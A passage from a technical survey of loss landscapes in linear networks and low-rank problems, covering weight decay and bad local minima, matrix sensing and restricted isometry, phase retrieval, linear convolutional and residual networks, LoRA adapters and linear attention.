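The roots are easier to interpret through the lowest loss that a component can have for a given s:

(s − y)² + Lλ^(1/L) s^(2/L).

With two layers, the penalty term is proportional to s, and the function is convex. With three or more, the penalty has infinite slope at s = 0, so a very small positive s always increases the penalty by more than it reduces the error. This makes s = 0 a local minimum. If there are two positive roots, the smaller is a local maximum and the larger is a second local minimum.

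The type of each critical point follows from its roots when L ≥ 3:

- The point is a strict saddle if any component is at its smaller positive root, or if the network keeps one component and drops another with a larger y.
- The point is a local minimum if the network keeps the components with the largest y, each at its larger root, and sets the rest to zero. It is global if every component also has its lowest possible loss.
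- The point is a non-strict saddle if the network keeps the components with the largest y and at least one of them is at a double root.

A network with three layers of at least two units each, trained on the target diag(3, 1) with a penalty of 0.2 per layer, has three kinds of local minimum. It can keep both components, only the larger one, or neither, with losses of about 1.79, 2.23 and 10 respectively. The last two are local minima because of weight decay. Without it, they correspond to plateaus around non-strict saddles, which gradient descent can eventually leave.

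A non-strict saddle exists exactly when

λ = yᵢ^(2L−2) · Lᴸ(L − 2)^(L−2) / (2L − 2)^(2L−2)

for one of the r largest singular values yᵢ of Y, where r is the bottleneck width and yᵢ is positive. This is a simplified form of the condition that Chen and colleagues give. At most r values of λ satisfy it, so a slight change to the penalty removes all non-strict saddles.

This classification requires orthonormal inputs. Kamber and Parhi describe matrix factorisation and network training as equivalent whenever the input covariance is invertible. That is true without a penalty, but the change of variables that removes X also changes the penalty on W₁. Chen and colleagues leave the general case open.

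### Three layers and a target of 1

With L = 3 and y = 1, dividing the equation by x gives x⁴ − √λ x + λ = 0 for the positive roots. The larger root has the same loss as zero when it also satisfies x⁴ = λ. Substituting this into the equation gives x = 2√λ, so λ = 1/16. The two positive roots merge when the derivative 4x³ − √λ also vanishes, which happens at λ = 27/256.

| λ | Larger root | Smaller root | Zero |
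|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/16 | global minimum | strict saddle | bad local minimum |
| exactly 1/16 | global minimum, s = 0.5 | strict saddle | global minimum |
| between 1/16 and 27/256 | bad local minimum | strict saddle | global minimum |
| exactly 27/256 | non-strict saddle, s = 0.25 | merged with the larger root | global minimum |
| above 27/256 | none | none | global minimum |

If all three penalties are equal, the thresholds are about 0.397 and 0.472 per layer. A penalty of 0.2 per layer gives λ = 0.008. The global minimum is then at s ≈ 0.78 with a loss of 0.557, while the loss is 1 at zero and 1.008 at the saddle between them. The barrier around the bad minimum at zero is low, but gradient descent with small steps cannot cross it.

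At λ = 27/256, the non-strict saddle has a loss of 1.125. As with the origin of x³ in the previous section, gradient descent converges to it from a whole region of starting points, here those with larger weights. When λ is slightly above 27/256, the saddle is gone but the slope nearby is still small, so training can slow down there before the weights shrink to zero.

### Unique solutions and equal sharpness

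In March 2026, Kamber and Parhi asked how much the global minima can differ in networks without a bottleneck and with the same penalty on every layer. All global minima then have the same end-to-end matrix, unless some singular value of the target is exactly at the point where zero and the larger root have equal loss, which is the tie at λ = 1/16 in the example. The set of such targets has zero volume in the space of matrices. The layers also have the same Frobenius norm at every global minimum.

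For networks with one unit per layer, they calculated the Hessian eigenvalues at a nonzero global minimum where each weight has absolute value w. There are L − 1 eigenvalues equal to 4ε, and the last one is

2Lw^(2L−2) + 4ε − 2Lε.

With three layers, target 1 and ε = 0.2, the eigenvalues are 0.8, 0.8 and about 3.93. Every global minimum has the same eigenvalues, so all are equally sharp (the loss curves upward equally steeply around each). Without weight decay, global minima can differ in sharpness. The formula does not apply when zero is the global minimum, where all eigenvalues are 2ε for L ≥ 3.

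For matrices, Kamber and Parhi proved a lower bound on the sum of the Hessian eigenvalues and left open whether any minimum attains it. The formula of Chen and colleagues implies that the global minima are equally sharp for matrices too. Outside the exceptional targets, rotations and reflections turn any global minimum into any other. They preserve the loss and the distances between weights, so the Hessian has the same eigenvalues at all of these minima.

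### Fewer flat saddles, more bad minima

Deep linear networks trained with squared error have no bad local minima, but they can have non-strict saddles. Adding weight decay makes every saddle strict for almost every value of the decay strength λ, but it can create bad local minima.

Weight decay makes convergence easier to prove. With small enough steps, gradient descent never increases the total loss, so ‖W_l‖² never exceeds the initial loss divided by λ_l. The weights therefore stay bounded, and for almost every λ, gradient descent converges to a local minimum from almost every starting point. The previous section's convergence theorem for stochastic gradient descent requires a steeper penalty than weight decay, and neither result guarantees a global minimum.

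The minimum that training reaches depends on the initial weights. Suppose that a network has L layers with one unit each, all weights start at the same positive value, the target is 1 and each layer has a small penalty ε. Training then ends at zero if the initial value is below a barrier at about ε^(1/(L−2)). With three layers and ε = 0.01, the barrier is at about 0.01. Training from 0.001 therefore ends at zero, whereas without weight decay it would escape the saddle there. The barrier is much higher in deeper networks. For ε = 0.0001, it is at about 0.0001 with three layers and about 0.32 with ten.

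Kamber and Parhi encountered this difficulty when they tested their threshold for collapse to zero. They trained three- and four-layer networks on random Gaussian targets for 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Above the threshold, the end-to-end matrix collapsed to zero, as predicted. But to get these results, they had to search exhaustively over training settings at each penalty level, because the landscape has bad local minima.

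## Fitting a low-rank matrix from partial measurements

The training data of a linear network usually determine the best unrestricted linear map, and training only has to find a low-rank approximation to it. In many other problems, the data give only partial information about the target. A recommendation system, for example, has to predict a whole table of ratings from the few that users have entered.

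In general, the task is to recover an unknown matrix M\* of low rank r\* from m numbers

bᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, M\*⟩ + ξᵢ,

where the matrices Aᵢ are known and ξᵢ is noise. This is called matrix sensing. In matrix completion, a special case, each measurement reveals one entry of M\*. If 𝒜(W) is the list of the m numbers ⟨Aᵢ, W⟩, the two-factor model has the loss

F(W₁, W₂) = ½‖𝒜(W₂W₁) − b‖².

The number of hidden units is the search rank r, which the user must choose, often without knowing r\*. Storing the factors instead of the full matrix saves a lot of memory. A 10,000×10,000 matrix has 100 million entries, but two factors with search rank 10 together have only 200,000. Convex methods, which penalise the nuclear norm, have to work with the full matrix.

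### Restricted isometry

If the measurements covered every entry equally, the loss would be ordinary squared error, which has a benign landscape for two layers. Restricted isometry describes how close a set of measurements comes to this ideal. The map 𝒜 has the property at rank k with constant δₖ < 1 if every matrix E of rank at most k satisfies

(1 − δₖ)‖E‖² ≤ ‖𝒜(E)‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖E‖².

With δₖ = 0, the measurements preserve the size of every such matrix exactly. With δₖ = ½, they can stretch one matrix's squared size three times as much as another's. This ratio, (1 + δₖ)/(1 − δₖ), is the condition number κₖ. Multiplying all measurements by the same constant does not change κₖ.

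When there are fewer measurements than entries, some nonzero matrices have measurements that are all zero. Restricted isometry at rank k ensures that every such matrix has rank above k. The error W₂W₁ − M\* has rank at most r + r\*, so if the property holds at that rank and there is no noise, M\* is the only matrix of the form W₂W₁ that fits the measurements exactly. If the entries of the Aᵢ are independent Gaussians, the property holds with high probability once m is at least a large enough constant times k(rows + columns)/δₖ².

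### The first proofs

In 2016, two groups proved that such problems have no bad local minima under certain conditions. Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro (*Global Optimality of Local Search for Low Rank Matrix Recovery*, 2016) studied symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, which they wrote as UUᵀ. Without noise, every local minimum recovers M\* if δ₂ᵣ < 1/5. If δ₂ᵣ < 1/10 and the search rank equals the true rank, every saddle is also strict. In their simulations with 100×100 matrices, gradient descent began to succeed at about 200 measurements per unit of rank. Random starts worked as well as the starts that earlier theory had required, which were computed from a singular value decomposition.

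Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, studied matrix completion. Restricted isometry fails in this problem because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has rank one, but all its measurements are zero. They therefore assumed that the target does not concentrate its weight in a few rows and that each entry is observed at random, and they added a penalty on large rows of the factor.

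A small example shows why completion needs such assumptions. Let the target be xxᵀ with x = (1, 0.1, 1), and suppose we observe every entry except the two equal to the product of the first and third coordinates. The observed entries determine x up to an overall sign, but the point (1, 0, −1) is a bad local minimum, with squared error 0.0401. The observed entries link the signs of the first and third coordinates only through the small middle one, and the third coordinate cannot change sign without passing through zero, where the error is much larger. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) uses the same mechanism to construct n×n problems of rank r with at least 2ⁿ⁻²ʳ − 1 inequivalent bad minima, which is 262,143 for n = 20 and r = 1.

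### The true factor as a direction of descent

Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, simplified these proofs and extended them to nonsymmetric completion and to robust principal component analysis, in which some entries of the matrix are corrupted. Their main idea is to move from the current factor U towards the true factor U\*. Since U\*R gives the same product for every rotation or reflection R, they choose the R that brings U\*R closest to U and take the direction from the difference Δ = U − U\*R.

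Let E = UUᵀ − M\* be the error and let D = ΔΔᵀ. Expanding (U − Δ)(U − Δ)ᵀ = M\* gives

UΔᵀ + ΔUᵀ = E + D.

The left side is the first-order change in the product along Δ. The second derivative of the loss along Δ is therefore

‖𝒜(E + D)‖² + 2⟨𝒜(E), 𝒜(D)⟩.

At a critical point, the first derivative ⟨𝒜(E), 𝒜(E + D)⟩ is zero, so ⟨𝒜(E), 𝒜(D)⟩ = −‖𝒜(E)‖². Substituting this gives

‖𝒜(D)‖² − 3‖𝒜(E)‖².

The choice of R guarantees that ‖D‖² ≤ 2‖E‖². By restricted isometry, the second derivative is then at most

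2(1 + δ)‖E‖² − 3(1 − δ)‖E‖² = −(1 − 5δ)‖E‖².

This is negative whenever δ < 1/5 and E is not zero, so every critical point with the wrong product is a strict saddle.

Ge, Jin and Zheng handle two separate factors by stacking them into one tall matrix and applying the symmetric argument. This requires a penalty that keeps the factors balanced, like the one used earlier for two-layer networks. The conversion also doubles the distortion, so their condition tightens from δ = 1/10 to δ = 1/20.

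### How much distortion is too much

A constant of 1/5 corresponds to a condition number of only 1.5. Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?*, put the condition numbers of measurements in real applications between 100 and 10,000. They also gave a 2×2 example with δ = ½ in which training can fail. Its target is diag(1, 0), the model is xxᵀ, and the loss expands to

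2(x₁² − 1)² + 8x₁²x₂² − 2x₂² + 2x₂⁴.

At (0, 1/√2) the gradient is zero, the loss is 1.5 and the Hessian is diag(0, 8). This point is a non-strict saddle, although Zhang and colleagues call it a spurious local minimum. Along the curve x₂² = ½ − 2x₁², the loss is 1.5 − 6x₁⁴, so it falls as soon as x₁ moves away from zero, but extremely slowly at first. Stochastic gradient descent failed in 12% of 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, though longer runs might have escaped the saddle.

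The example still shows that no guarantee about second-order critical points can extend to δ = ½. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that such a guarantee holds for every δ < ½, and *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima* (2019) proved this for rank-one targets.

### The threshold for each search rank

In April 2026, McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, determined how much distortion the two-factor model tolerates at each search rank. They allow noise and add weight decay, (λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), which acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on the product. The critical constant is

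δ_crit = 1/(1 + √(r\*/r)).

If the restricted isometry constant δ at rank r + r\* is below δ_crit, every second-order critical point satisfies

‖W₂W₁ − M\*‖ ≤ [6√r\* λ + √(r + r\*) max(ν − λ, 0)] / (δ_crit − δ).

Here ν is the largest singular value of ξ₁A₁ + … + ξₘAₘ and measures the noise.

| Search rank | Critical constant | Same limit as a condition number | Rank at which it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
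| r\* | 1/2 | 3 | 2r\* |
| 4r\* | 2/3 | 5 | 5r\* |
| 9r\* | 3/4 | 7 | 10r\* |

Without noise or weight decay, the right side of the bound is zero. Every second-order critical point then recovers M\*, so the landscape is benign, and no balancing penalty is needed. The proof again compares the model with the true matrix. It splits the error into the part the model can change to first order and the part it can't, and gives the two parts different weights. Choosing the best weights gives the exact threshold.

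With noise but no weight decay, the bound grows like √(r + r\*), because spare hidden units can fit the noise. McRae and Zhang show with a fully observed example that this growth is unavoidable. In their example, the noise replaces a rank-one target with a matrix that has r singular values equal to 1, in unrelated directions. With r = 8, the global minimum without weight decay has an error of 3. With weight decay λ = 1, the solution is zero and the error is 1.

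If λ is at least ν, the second term disappears and the numerator no longer depends on the search rank. However, weight decay also shrinks the estimate, which adds error even when there is no noise. With the stated constants, setting λ = ν gives a smaller bound than λ = 0 only if r exceeds 35r\*. Since these are upper bounds, weight decay may still help at lower search ranks.

### A larger search rank can create a bad minimum

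The critical constant rises with the search rank, which seems to support a common belief that extra rank improves the landscape. Earlier theory supported it too. Richard Zhang (2022), in *Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization*, proved for symmetric matrices that there are no bad local minima if

r > ¼(κ − 1)² r\*,

where κ is the condition number of the loss over matrices of *all* ranks. In one of his experiments with a true rank of 2, accelerated gradient descent started near a bad point and failed in about 95 of 100 runs with search rank 3. With search rank 4, it succeeded in all 100.

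In that theorem, κ stays fixed while r grows, so a large enough search rank always satisfies the condition. But κ is finite only if the measurements distinguish all matrices, including those of full rank, which is impossible with fewer measurements than unknown entries. The guarantee then has to use restricted isometry at rank r + r\* instead. Raising r relaxes the limit on the isometry constant, but it also enlarges the set of matrices to which the limit applies. If δₖ rises quickly with k, a larger r can therefore make the condition harder to satisfy.

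A 3×3 case of the construction by McRae and Zhang shows this happening. The target is M\* = diag(1, 0, 0), and the measurements satisfy

‖𝒜(E)‖² = ‖E‖² − ¾⟨G, E⟩², with G = diag(1/√2, −½, −½).

They therefore shrink the squared size of any error proportional to G to a quarter. The consequences depend on the search rank:

| Search rank | Relevant condition number | Limit | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
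| 1 | 2.29 | 3 | benign |
| 2 | 4 | 3.83 | bad local minimum |
| 3 | 4 | 4.46 | benign |

At search rank 2, the bad minimum has the product diag(0, 0.424, 0.424) and a loss of 0.2. Its error, diag(−1, 0.424, 0.424), is nearly proportional to −G, so it has little effect on the measurements. The only first-order improvement would be to increase the top left entry, where the slope is −0.4. But both hidden units are already in use, so the rank can't increase, and raising that entry to a small value s requires off-diagonal entries that add at least 0.424s to the loss. Raising the entry reduces the loss by only 0.4s, so the total loss increases.

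With one hidden unit, the corresponding point is diag(0, 0.326, 0). A single wrong component approximates the target less well, and the same move now lowers the loss by 0.538s while raising it by only 0.326s, so the point is a strict saddle. With three hidden units, the spare unit can increase the top left entry directly.

Increasing the search rank can create a bad local minimum even when the measurements are nearly perfect at low rank. For a rank-one target, McRae and Zhang can construct measurements whose condition number at rank 2 is only 1.11. These measurements produce no bad local minimum at search rank 1, but they do produce one at search rank 19.

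The measurements in the 3×3 example were designed to make recovery difficult, so McRae and Zhang also tested random ones. They used 50×51 targets of rank 2, 475 noiseless Gaussian measurements, and very little weight decay. For each search rank, they averaged the recovery error over 50 draws of the measurements. The solver recovered the target at search rank 2, failed in some cases at slightly higher ranks, and succeeded again as the rank increased further. The 3×3 example shows the same pattern. The experiment covered only one problem size and measured recovery error without classifying the critical points. McRae and Zhang leave an explanation to future work.

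This finding matters in practice because people usually respond to a difficult landscape by raising the search rank. Convex methods can recover M\* whenever the constant at rank 2r\* is below 1/√2, or about 0.71, while the two-factor model with r = r\* is guaranteed only up to 0.5. Raising the search rank to 6r\* closes this gap if the constant is still no more than 0.71 at rank 7r\*, but otherwise it may not help. A search rank equal to the smaller dimension of the matrix always makes the landscape benign, but it eliminates the memory savings.

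Some algorithms can succeed even when bad minima exist. McRae and Zhang point out that some methods that start from small random weights and stop early need restricted isometry only at ranks near r\*, no matter how large the search rank is. But those guarantees require much smaller restricted isometry constants.

### Phase retrieval, where modest extra rank helps

In phase retrieval, the measurements of an unknown vector x\* are the magnitudes |⟨aᵢ, x\*⟩|. The problem arises in optical imaging, where a detector records the intensity of light but not its phase. Squaring the measurements makes them linear in the rank-one matrix x\*x\*ᵀ, with Aᵢ = aᵢaᵢᵀ.

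Restricted isometry fails here even for Gaussian vectors aᵢ. Suppose x\* has 1,000 entries and there are 10,000 measurements. The matrix a₁a₁ᵀ/‖a₁‖² has norm 1, but its first measurement is about 1,000. The square of that measurement, divided by 10,000, is about 100, so the average squared measurement is at least about 100. For a typical rank-one matrix of norm 1 with no negative eigenvalue, the average is about 3. The number of measurements would have to grow with the square of the dimension d to remove this discrepancy.

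McRae (2026), in *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, therefore uses a different argument to show that the landscape is benign with search rank 1 if the number of Gaussian measurements is a large enough multiple of d log d. With a search rank of order log d, a multiple of d is enough, which is the best possible rate. In simulations with d = 50 and few measurements, search rank 3 recovered the signal in all 100 trials, while ranks 1 and 2 failed in some.

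Extra rank is safer here because neither the model XXᵀ nor the matrices Aᵢ have negative eigenvalues. McRae splits the error into a low-rank part and a part that may have high rank but has no negative eigenvalues. Every measurement of the second part is zero or positive, so its components cannot cancel, and the measurements detect it whatever its rank. The measurements in the 3×3 counterexample are not restricted in this way, so they can miss a high-rank error.

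### Absolute error and deeper factorisations

Squared error weights large errors heavily, so a few badly corrupted measurements can ruin a fit. Absolute error is less sensitive to them, but it can make the landscape worse. *Blessing of Depth in Linear Regression* (Ma and Fattahi, 2022) studies linear regression networks whose coefficients are the entrywise product of N weight vectors, trained on data where some targets contain gross errors.

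When there are at most a tenth as many examples as coefficients, then with probability at least 1/16, some weights that represent the true coefficients are provably not even a local minimum, because the model can reduce its error on corrupted examples without changing its predictions on clean ones. The model with the lowest loss therefore fits the corruption, so ruling out bad local minima would not be enough to recover the true coefficients.

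If N is at least 2, the simple method of starting from small weights and following subgradients, which replace the gradient where the absolute value has a kink, still succeeds. Ma and Fattahi prove that it comes close to a balanced version of the true solution and stays there for a long time. Within a distance s of that solution, the loss can fall by at most order sᴺ, so a deeper model drifts away more slowly, although it also takes longer to train. In their test with 500 coefficients and 300 examples, a tenth of them corrupted, ordinary regression soon fitted the errors, and the three-layer model came closer to the true coefficients than the two-layer one. Their theorems assume Gaussian inputs and true coefficients that are nonnegative and mostly zero.

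Another line of work replaces the matrix of weights with a higher-order tensor, which can turn bad local minima into strict saddles. The tensor may be too large to store, so Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Minima Provably in Non-convex Matrix Sensing*, calculate the escape direction it would provide and translate that into a jump in the original weights. Under their conditions, the jump lowers the loss without random noise. One of their demonstrations is weaker evidence than it appears, because it uses the 2×2 example above, where the supposed local minimum is a non-strict saddle.

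### How sensitive the solutions are to noise

An error bound for all second-order critical points does not distinguish between them. Shi and Ma (2026), in *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing*, asked how much an individual solution moves when the measurements change by a noise vector ξ. They consider symmetric matrices and a solution M that uses all its hidden units. If the noise is small enough, M is connected to a critical point M₀ of the noiseless problem, and

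‖M − M₀‖ ≤ 2√(1 + δ) ‖ξ‖ / (1 − δ − ρ).

The number ρ, which depends on the solution, measures the steepest improvement available in directions the model does not use, relative to the smallest positive eigenvalue of M. With δ = 0.2, the bound is 2.7‖ξ‖ if ρ = 0 but 11‖ξ‖ if ρ = 0.6. Two solutions with the same search rank can therefore differ considerably in sensitivity. A higher search rank generally increases sensitivity, partly because the extra eigenvalues tend to be small.

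The bound concerns only stability. A stable solution can still be wrong if the search rank exceeds r\*, because M₀ then has too high a rank to equal M\*. A second-order critical point with an unused hidden unit has a stronger guarantee, since it is a global minimum and lies within ‖ξ‖/√(1 − δ) of M\*.

Shi and Ma also designed a training method that balances the eigenvalues during training to favour less sensitive solutions. It reduced sensitivity by 18–29% for measurements that respond equally to all directions, and by 87–89% for measurements that respond weakly to some directions. The reconstruction error did not increase in either case.

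## Linear networks with convolutional, residual, attention or adapter layers

In the networks discussed so far, every entry of every weight matrix could change independently. Many practical architectures restrict the matrices. For example, a convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position of its input. In 1989, Baldi asked whether linear networks with restricted connections can have bad local minima under squared loss. Kohn, Merkh, Montúfar and Trager showed in *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* that they can.

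### Convolution as polynomial multiplication

A one-dimensional convolution slides a short list of weights, the filter, along the input and computes a weighted sum at each stop. The stride is the number of positions it moves between stops. Two convolutions in a row amount to a single convolution with a longer filter. With stride one, the filters (a, b) and (c, d) combine into

(ac, ad + bc, bd).

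These are the coefficients of (ax + b)(cx + d). In general, if we read each filter as the coefficients of a polynomial, stacking stride-one layers multiplies the polynomials.

This limits what the network can compute. The combined filter (p, m, q) must satisfy m² ≥ 4pq, because

(ad + bc)² − 4(ac)(bd) = (ad − bc)² ≥ 0.

This is the discriminant condition for a quadratic to have real roots. A filter with an even number of entries gives a polynomial of odd degree, which has at least one real root, so the product of two such polynomials has at least two real roots. A stride-one network can therefore represent every filter of its combined length only if at most one of its filters has even size, and this condition is also sufficient.

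Two-dimensional filters are even more restrictive. Two 2×2 filters combine into a 3×3 filter, but the filters they can produce form a seven-dimensional subset of the nine-dimensional space of 3×3 filters.

### A bad local minimum from two filters

Suppose the target filter is (1, 0, 0.8), which violates the discriminant condition because 0 is less than 3.2. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the squared loss is, up to scale,

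(p − 1)² + m² + (q − 0.8)².

The filters (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8) both satisfy the condition, but the first has loss 0.64 and the second has loss 1, so the second is not a global minimum.

To see that it is a local minimum, take any nearby filter that the network can represent. Since q is close to 0.8 and therefore positive, the condition gives p ≤ m²/(4q). The target value of p is 1, so the loss is lowest when p is as large as this limit allows. Hence

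loss ≥ (1 − m²/(4q))² + m² + (q − 0.8)² ≥ 1 + (1 − 1/(2q))m² + (q − 0.8)².

The coefficient of m² is 0.375 at q = 0.8 and stays positive as long as q exceeds ½, so no nearby filter has a loss below 1. Every pair of filters (0, b) and (0, d) with bd = 0.8 is therefore a bad local minimum of the training loss.

Along the edge of the representable set, where m² = 4pq with p and q nonnegative, the loss is

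(p − 1)² + 4pq + (q − 0.8)².

This is the same function as in the earlier rank-one example, where off-diagonal errors counted twice, so the barrier between the two minima is again at 1.12. Here the loss is ordinary squared error on uncorrelated data, and the restriction on the layers creates the problem. A fully connected network with the same three inputs, two hidden units and one output could fit the target exactly.

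Different data can remove the bad minimum. If the network has a single output and the middle input has half the variance of the other two, ½m² replaces m² in the loss. The coefficient of m² in the calculation above becomes −0.125 at q = 0.8, so (0, 0, 0.8) is a saddle. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* shows that with this weighting, the loss has one minimum and one saddle for almost every target outside the representable set. The weighting helps less in deeper networks. With filters of sizes 3, 2 and 2, all converged runs reached the same solution for 32% of random targets under the corresponding weighting and 22.5% under equal weighting.

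### Bad minima when every filter is representable

A linear convolutional network with filters of sizes 2 and 3 can represent every filter of size 4, because every real cubic has a real root. The representable filters therefore form a vector space, on which squared error has no bad local minima, but the training loss as a function of the filter weights can still have one.

Kohn, Merkh, Montúfar and Trager give the target (1, 1, 0.1, 0.1), which corresponds to (x + 1)(x² + 0.1). The filters (1, 0.058) and (1.000, 0.942, 0.051) form a local minimum with a loss of about 0.009. Fixing the first entry of the first filter at 1 removes the freedom to rescale the filters against each other, and all Hessian eigenvalues at this minimum are then positive.

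This minimum is spurious in the sense of Trager and colleagues, since the layers alone create it. In a fully connected network, some nearby weights with the same product would have a nonzero gradient. In a convolutional network, nearby weights with the same product differ only by rescaling, because a nonzero polynomial has only finitely many factorisations into factors of given degrees, up to rescaling. Rescaling never turns a critical point into a noncritical one.

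For stride-one networks with a smooth convex loss, the polynomials of at least two layers share a factor at every critical point that is not a global minimum. In the last example, both polynomials vanish at x ≈ −0.058. Two filters that both begin with zero, such as (0, b) and (0, d), also count as sharing a factor.

The choice of layers matters even among networks that compute the same functions. Filter sizes (4, 2) and (3, 2, 2) give the same set of combined filters. In an experiment with 10,000 random data sets for each architecture, gradient descent reached almost zero loss on one common class of representable targets in 83–87% of runs with sizes (4, 2). With sizes (3, 2, 2), it did so in only 46–62%, depending on the starting weights. These figures omit runs that did not converge within 15,000 steps. A tiny gradient at the end of a run also does not prove that the end point is a local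 minimum.

### Larger strides

If the first layer has stride two, the filters (a, b) and (c, d) combine into (ac, bc, ad, bd). *Algebraic Complexity and Neurovariety of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Shahverdi, 2024) uses this example to connect convolutions with low-rank matrices. Written as a 2×2 matrix with rows (ac, bc) and (ad, bd), the combined filter has rank at most one, and the two filters can produce every such matrix. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, training is therefore ordinary rank-one approximation, and the landscape is benign.

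In *Function Space and Critical Points of Linear Convolutional Networks*, Kohn, Montúfar and colleagues (2023) studied networks in which every stride exceeds one, except possibly the last stride, which does not affect the combined filter. They assumed squared loss and at least as many training examples as entries in the combined filter. They proved that, for almost all such data, every critical point either computes the zero map or is pure, so it is also a critical point of the loss over the representable filters. Larger strides therefore rule out the kind of minimum in the cubic example, but not all bad minima.

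The four-entry filter shows the difference. Suppose the network has one output, the inputs are uncorrelated with variances 1, 2, 2 and 1, and the target is (1, 0, 0, 0.8). The loss is the unequally weighted loss from the earlier rank-one example, so (0, 0, 0, 0.8) is a bad local minimum. The loss curves upward around it in every direction within the representable set, so small changes to the data do not remove it.

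Shahverdi counts the critical points, including those with complex entries. For the four-entry filter and typical data, there are six nonzero critical points, compared with two for the best rank-one approximation of a 2×2 matrix under the Frobenius norm. The count is an upper limit on the number of real critical points and does not determine how many are minima.

### Layers that respect a symmetry

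Some restrictions leave the landscape benign. For example, if a network's output must stay the same when two of its inputs are swapped, the corresponding columns of its end-to-end matrix must be equal. The output then depends on those two inputs only through their sum, so training becomes rank-constrained regression with one fewer input.

*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) studies this problem for finite cyclic groups of symmetries, squared loss and an invertible input covariance. Over the representable matrices, all critical points except the global optimum are saddles. Training on all symmetric copies of the data gives the same critical points as building the symmetry into the network. Penalising violations of the symmetry adds critical points, but these are also saddles. The theorem concerns end-to-end matrices, but the earlier results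 about weights also apply if a fully connected network receives the symmetric combinations as its inputs. Networks that impose a symmetry separately on each layer need their own analysis, as with convolutional networks.

### Residual networks near the identity

A linear residual layer adds its input x to Ax, so it computes (I + A)x. Hardt and Ma (2016), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, gave a short proof that linear residual networks of any depth have no bad local minima. When the layers are near the identity, there are no saddles either.

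Suppose the largest singular value of every A_l is below 1. Then every factor I + A_l is invertible. The derivative with respect to A_l is zero when

[(I + A_L)⋯(I + A_{l+1})]ᵀ G [(I + A_{l−1})⋯(I + A₁)]ᵀ = 0,

where G is the gradient with respect to the end-to-end matrix. Both bracketed products are invertible, so G = 0. With a convex differentiable loss, every critical point in this region is therefore a global minimum.

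By the same argument, if no singular value of any A_l exceeds τ < 1, the gradient for each layer has norm at least (1 − τ)^(L−1)‖G‖. In a ten-layer network, the factor (1 − τ)^(L−1) is 0.39 for τ = 0.1 but only 0.002 for τ = 0.5.

Adding the identity only shifts the coordinates, so the saddles of an ordinary square network still exist. At depth three or more, the flat saddle at zero weights moves to A_l = −I for every layer, far from the usual starting point A_l = 0.

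Whether the region contains a global minimum depends on the target and the depth. With one unit per layer and a target of 100, equal layers need A_l = 100^(1/L) − 1. This is 1.51 for five layers, which is outside the region, but 0.58 for ten and 0.10 for fifty, which are inside it. More generally, a deep enough residual network can represent any matrix with a positive determinant while staying close to the identity. Networks in the region cannot represent a matrix with a negative determinant at any depth, because every factor has a positive determinant. For the target −1, the region contains no critical points, and gradient descent has to leave it. Shamir's networks, which train exponentially slowly, have this target.

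Guarantees for gradient descent are narrower than the landscape result. *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations* (2018) restricts the target to positive definite matrices. According to *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?* (2018), convergence results of this type also require a symmetric target and inputs with equal variance in every direction.

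### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a trained model with few trainable parameters by freezing a weight matrix W₀ and adding a product BA of two thin matrices. Training usually starts with one of them zero and the other random, so the model's outputs are unchanged at first. But the gradient for the zero matrix generally isn't zero, so training does not start at a saddle.

For a single linear layer with squared loss, the earlier theory applies directly:

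‖(W₀ + BA)X − Y‖² = ‖BAX − (Y − W₀X)‖².

This is a two-layer linear network trained on the errors of the original model, and its landscape is benign for any data and any adapter rank. The landscape is also benign if the adapted matrix lies inside a deep linear network whose other layers are frozen, since those layers only change coordinates on either side of BA. This argument fails when several layers are adapted at once, because the adapters are then multiplied together.

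Real models are nonlinear. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) replaces the model by its first-order approximation around the trained weights, which is reasonable only if fine-tuning changes the model little. With N training examples, K outputs and adapter rank r, the theorem requires

r(r + 1)/2 > KN.

It also adds a small random term to the loss that is quadratic in the adapter weights. Every second-order critical point of the altered loss is then a global minimum, with or without weight decay.

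The condition comes from counting equations. If an adapter has an idle unit, the argument from the section on weight decay shows that a second-order critical point is a global minimum. If all r units are in use, the gradient equations impose r(r + 1)/2 independent constraints, and the random term makes it practically impossible to satisfy them all with only the KN adjustable numbers that come from the data.

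The rank requirement is hard to meet, since rank 8 covers at most 35 example outputs and 1,000 examples with one output each need rank 45. The theorem also requires the random term, which nobody adds in practice. Its corollary for the original loss is weaker and guarantees only that a second-order critical point of the loss with this term has nearly the lowest possible original loss.

*LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (2025) drops the linear approximation. If the adapter rank is at least the rank r\* of the global minimiser, then under the paper's conditions on the loss, a second-order critical point is either a global minimum of low rank and small size or a bad solution of high rank and large size, far from the global minimum. The theorem thus allows bad local minima, but they should be easy to notice, and in the paper's experiments they generalised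 poorly.

Starting from a zero product and using weight decay both favour small solutions, so training is unlikely to end at the bad ones. This argument is plausible and backed by experiments, but it is not part of the landscape theorem. The theorem also gives no way to know r\* in advance.

### Linear attention on in-context regression

In-context regression tests whether a model can learn from examples in its input without changing its parameters. Each training sequence contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) from a new linear function y = wᵀx, followed by a query x whose label the model must predict. An attention layer compares the query with each example and averages the examples' contributions, weighting each by how well the example matches the query. Linear attention leaves out the softmax that normally turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one.

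Take one such layer in which the comparisons use only the inputs xᵢ and the contributions only the labels yᵢ. Its prediction is

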